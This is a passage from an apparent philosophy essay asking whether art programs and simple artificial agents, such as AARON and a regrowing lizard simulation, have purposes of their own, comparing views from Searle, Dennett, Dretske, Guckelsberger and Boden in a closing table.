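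Guckelsberger and colleagues build on Jonas to explain what is missing from art programs. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool about a portrait, with the program always answering truthfully. It painted the portrait this way because a newspaper article set its mood. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and he wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. The answers end with how the program looks to others and include nothing that matters to the program. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that people also get their values from others, but they object that a program like this gets its goals *only* from others.

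A body and curiosity aren't enough to give a program a purpose of its own. In *Curious Whispers*, a group of small robots listen for tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, and make up their own when the others' tunes are dull. No person tells them which tune to prefer, but someone decided that they should be curious, and could instead have made them hide in a dark room.

For goals to be a system's own, Guckelsberger and colleagues adopt two conditions from the researchers Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke:

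- *Constitutive autonomy*: the system must generate its own identity. Its processes have to sustain one another and keep it distinct from its surroundings, as a living cell makes the membrane that holds it together.
- *Adaptivity*: the system must regulate what it does in relation to the limits within which it can survive. It has to respond to signs that it is approaching a limit, before it reaches it.

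Together these give the system a simple standard of value, because a change is good for the system if it moves the system away from the limit and bad if it moves the system closer. Since no fixed set of responses can cover every threat, the system will sometimes have to respond in new ways. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this "adaptive creativity" and expect to find it even in very simple organisms. They say the two conditions are necessary for intentional agency but may not be sufficient.

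One way to build such a system might be to have it maximise "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can affect what it later senses. In the usual definition,

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

where $s$ is the agent's present situation, $A$ is its action, $S'$ is what it senses afterwards, and $I$ is the information that one carries about the other. The agent's empowerment is the largest value it could get by varying how often it takes each action. If a robot can reliably reach eight places that it can tell apart, its empowerment is 3 bits. If a jammed wheel leaves it only two, this falls to 1 bit, and with a flat battery it is 0. Guckelsberger and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for the ability to survive, and cite simulations in which agents that maximise it adapt to keep themselves going.

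Survival may not end the questioning, because we can still ask why an organism keeps itself alive. The answer seems to be that its ancestors did, which is a fact about natural selection and not the organism's own reason. Engineers could also build a self-maintaining robot just so that it could draw longer without repairs. By Popa's reasoning, its survival would then be another sub-goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues would presumably answer that the robot's existence is at stake whatever the engineers wanted, and the sheepdog example suggests they would be right.

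People also have purposes that do nothing for their survival, and some that endanger it. A painter may keep using a poisonous white paint because she likes how it looks. Guckelsberger and colleagues doubt that the curious robots own their goal because it is unclear how choosing tunes helps a robot survive. The same doubt would apply to the painter's choice of white. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that there is a gap between their minimal agents and human creativity, and leave it to later research.

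On this view, a bacterium that plans nothing is a better candidate for having a purpose than AARON. A plan makes no difference unless it helps to maintain the program, so neither the planner nor the neighbour rule qualifies. The lizard is a less certain case. It restores itself after damage, but the computer supplies everything its cells need, and nothing physical threatens them. Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, restrict this kind of embodiment to physical systems, which would exclude the lizard. They reviewed 36 conference papers on embodiment and found only one, the 2017 paper, that applied the idea to machines.

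### Whether the goals must be conscious

None of these conditions mentions consciousness directly, although Searle's argument depends on whether anyone in the room understands. Pearson and colleagues read Gaut, Runco, Livingston, and Stokes and Paul, among others, as requiring conscious goals for creativity. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul say that people are reluctant to call a program creative because real creativity is an expression of agency.

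Dung, by contrast, defines agency without reference to consciousness, for two reasons. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, we would be equally unsure which systems are agents. And a separate concept of agency can explain differences between animals or machines that the concept of consciousness can't. He thinks a system has full intentional agency if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He admits that this relies on the controversial assumption that an agent need not be conscious. Ward and colleagues define intention by how an agent's choice would change if a result were guaranteed, without mentioning experience.

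*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) traces the dispute to what beliefs and desires are. If they are states that play a certain role in guiding action, an unconscious system could have them. But if a belief involves a conscious feeling of how the world is, and a desire involves a conscious feeling of how it ought to be, an unconscious system could have neither, however much it planned.

People's unconscious actions count against the strictest version of the requirement, that a being must be conscious of its purpose when it acts. A driver changes gear on purpose without thinking about it, and Pearson and colleagues report that Langland-Hassan and Boden both doubt that artists usually pursue conscious intentions while creating. But this shows only that a conscious being can have a purpose it isn't conscious of at the time. Someone could still hold that only beings capable of consciousness have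 purposes.

Pearson and colleagues cite the philosopher Tom McClelland, who says that believers in artificial creativity can deny that agency requires consciousness, and that this leaves the two sides in a stalemate.

If purposes must be conscious, the intervention test can't show that a system has one, and whether the planner or the neighbour rule has a purpose depends on whether it is conscious. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies whether language models represent future outcomes, says that such a representation may support reasoning about means and ends but isn't sufficient for intentional agency and need not involve any experience. If purposes needn't be conscious, a system could have purposes of its own without there being anyone to whom their success matters. We would then need a further argument to show that we owed it anything for having them.

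### Boden's degrees of autonomy

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote about AARON for many years, thought it a mistake to expect a yes-or-no answer. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what "we know how to order it to perform", and separates it into four questions. She answers yes to three of them, which are whether computing can help to explain human creativity, whether computers could appear creative, and whether they could appear to recognise creativity. The other is whether a computer could really be creative, so that the credit didn't all belong to the programmer. She thinks facts about programs can't settle this by themselves, because it is partly a moral decision about whether to take a computer's goals and interests seriously, as we do one another's.

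Her essay "Autonomy and Artificiality" (1996) is more useful for comparing programs. In it, she says autonomy comes in degrees and depends on three things: how far a system's responses depend on inner mechanisms shaped by the past, not just on its present surroundings; how far it generated those mechanisms itself; and how far it can reflect on them or modify them to suit its problem.

A plan can affect the first and third of Boden's measures. The board-switching program's response to a blank sheet depends on which board it has already chosen, and it can change that choice when a stray mark rules the board out. The neighbour rule responds only to the squares next to the pen and can't change anything about itself. But a programmer wrote both, so they don't differ on the second measure. Boden's account therefore gives the planner somewhat more autonomy, but doesn't make its goal any less the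 programmer's.

McCormack and colleagues describe a distinction Boden drew elsewhere between two kinds of autonomy in computer art. These are self-organisation, as in living things that regulate themselves, and the intentional autonomy of human free will, which involves beliefs and desires. The 2009 version of AARON, which grew its forms from local rules, may have had more self-organising autonomy than the versions that planned, though neither clearly had any intentional autonomy. McCormack and colleagues find no evidence of intentional autonomy in the sort of network that produced the *Belamy* portrait, but see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have it.

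Boden treats autonomy as a matter of degree, but she doesn't say how much the planner would need for its purpose to be its own. She could argue that there may be no such threshold, just as no particular birthday makes a child's aims her own.

### Where each position draws the line

The table applies these positions to four of the systems. The neighbour rule and the lizard's rule are both local.

| Position | Board-switching program | Neighbour rule | Regrowing lizard | Sokoban network |
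|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No purpose | No purpose | No purpose | No purpose |
| Dennett | Has a goal | No goal | Has a goal | Has a goal |
| Dretske | Only the programmer's | Only the programmer's | Possibly its own | Probably its own |
| Guckelsberger and colleagues | Only the programmer's | Only the programmer's | Doubtful | Only the designers' |
| Consciousness required | Only if conscious | Only if conscious | Only if conscious | Only if conscious |
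| Boden | Some autonomy | Very little | Some autonomy | More autonomy |

Only Dennett and Boden separate the board-switching program from the neighbour rule. If we replace the board-switching program with the stored-list program, which also has a plan but never reads the sheet, Dennett no longer separates the two, and Boden has little basis for doing so. Dretske separates the two hand-written programs from the two trained systems, and each of those pairs contains one planner and one local-rule system.
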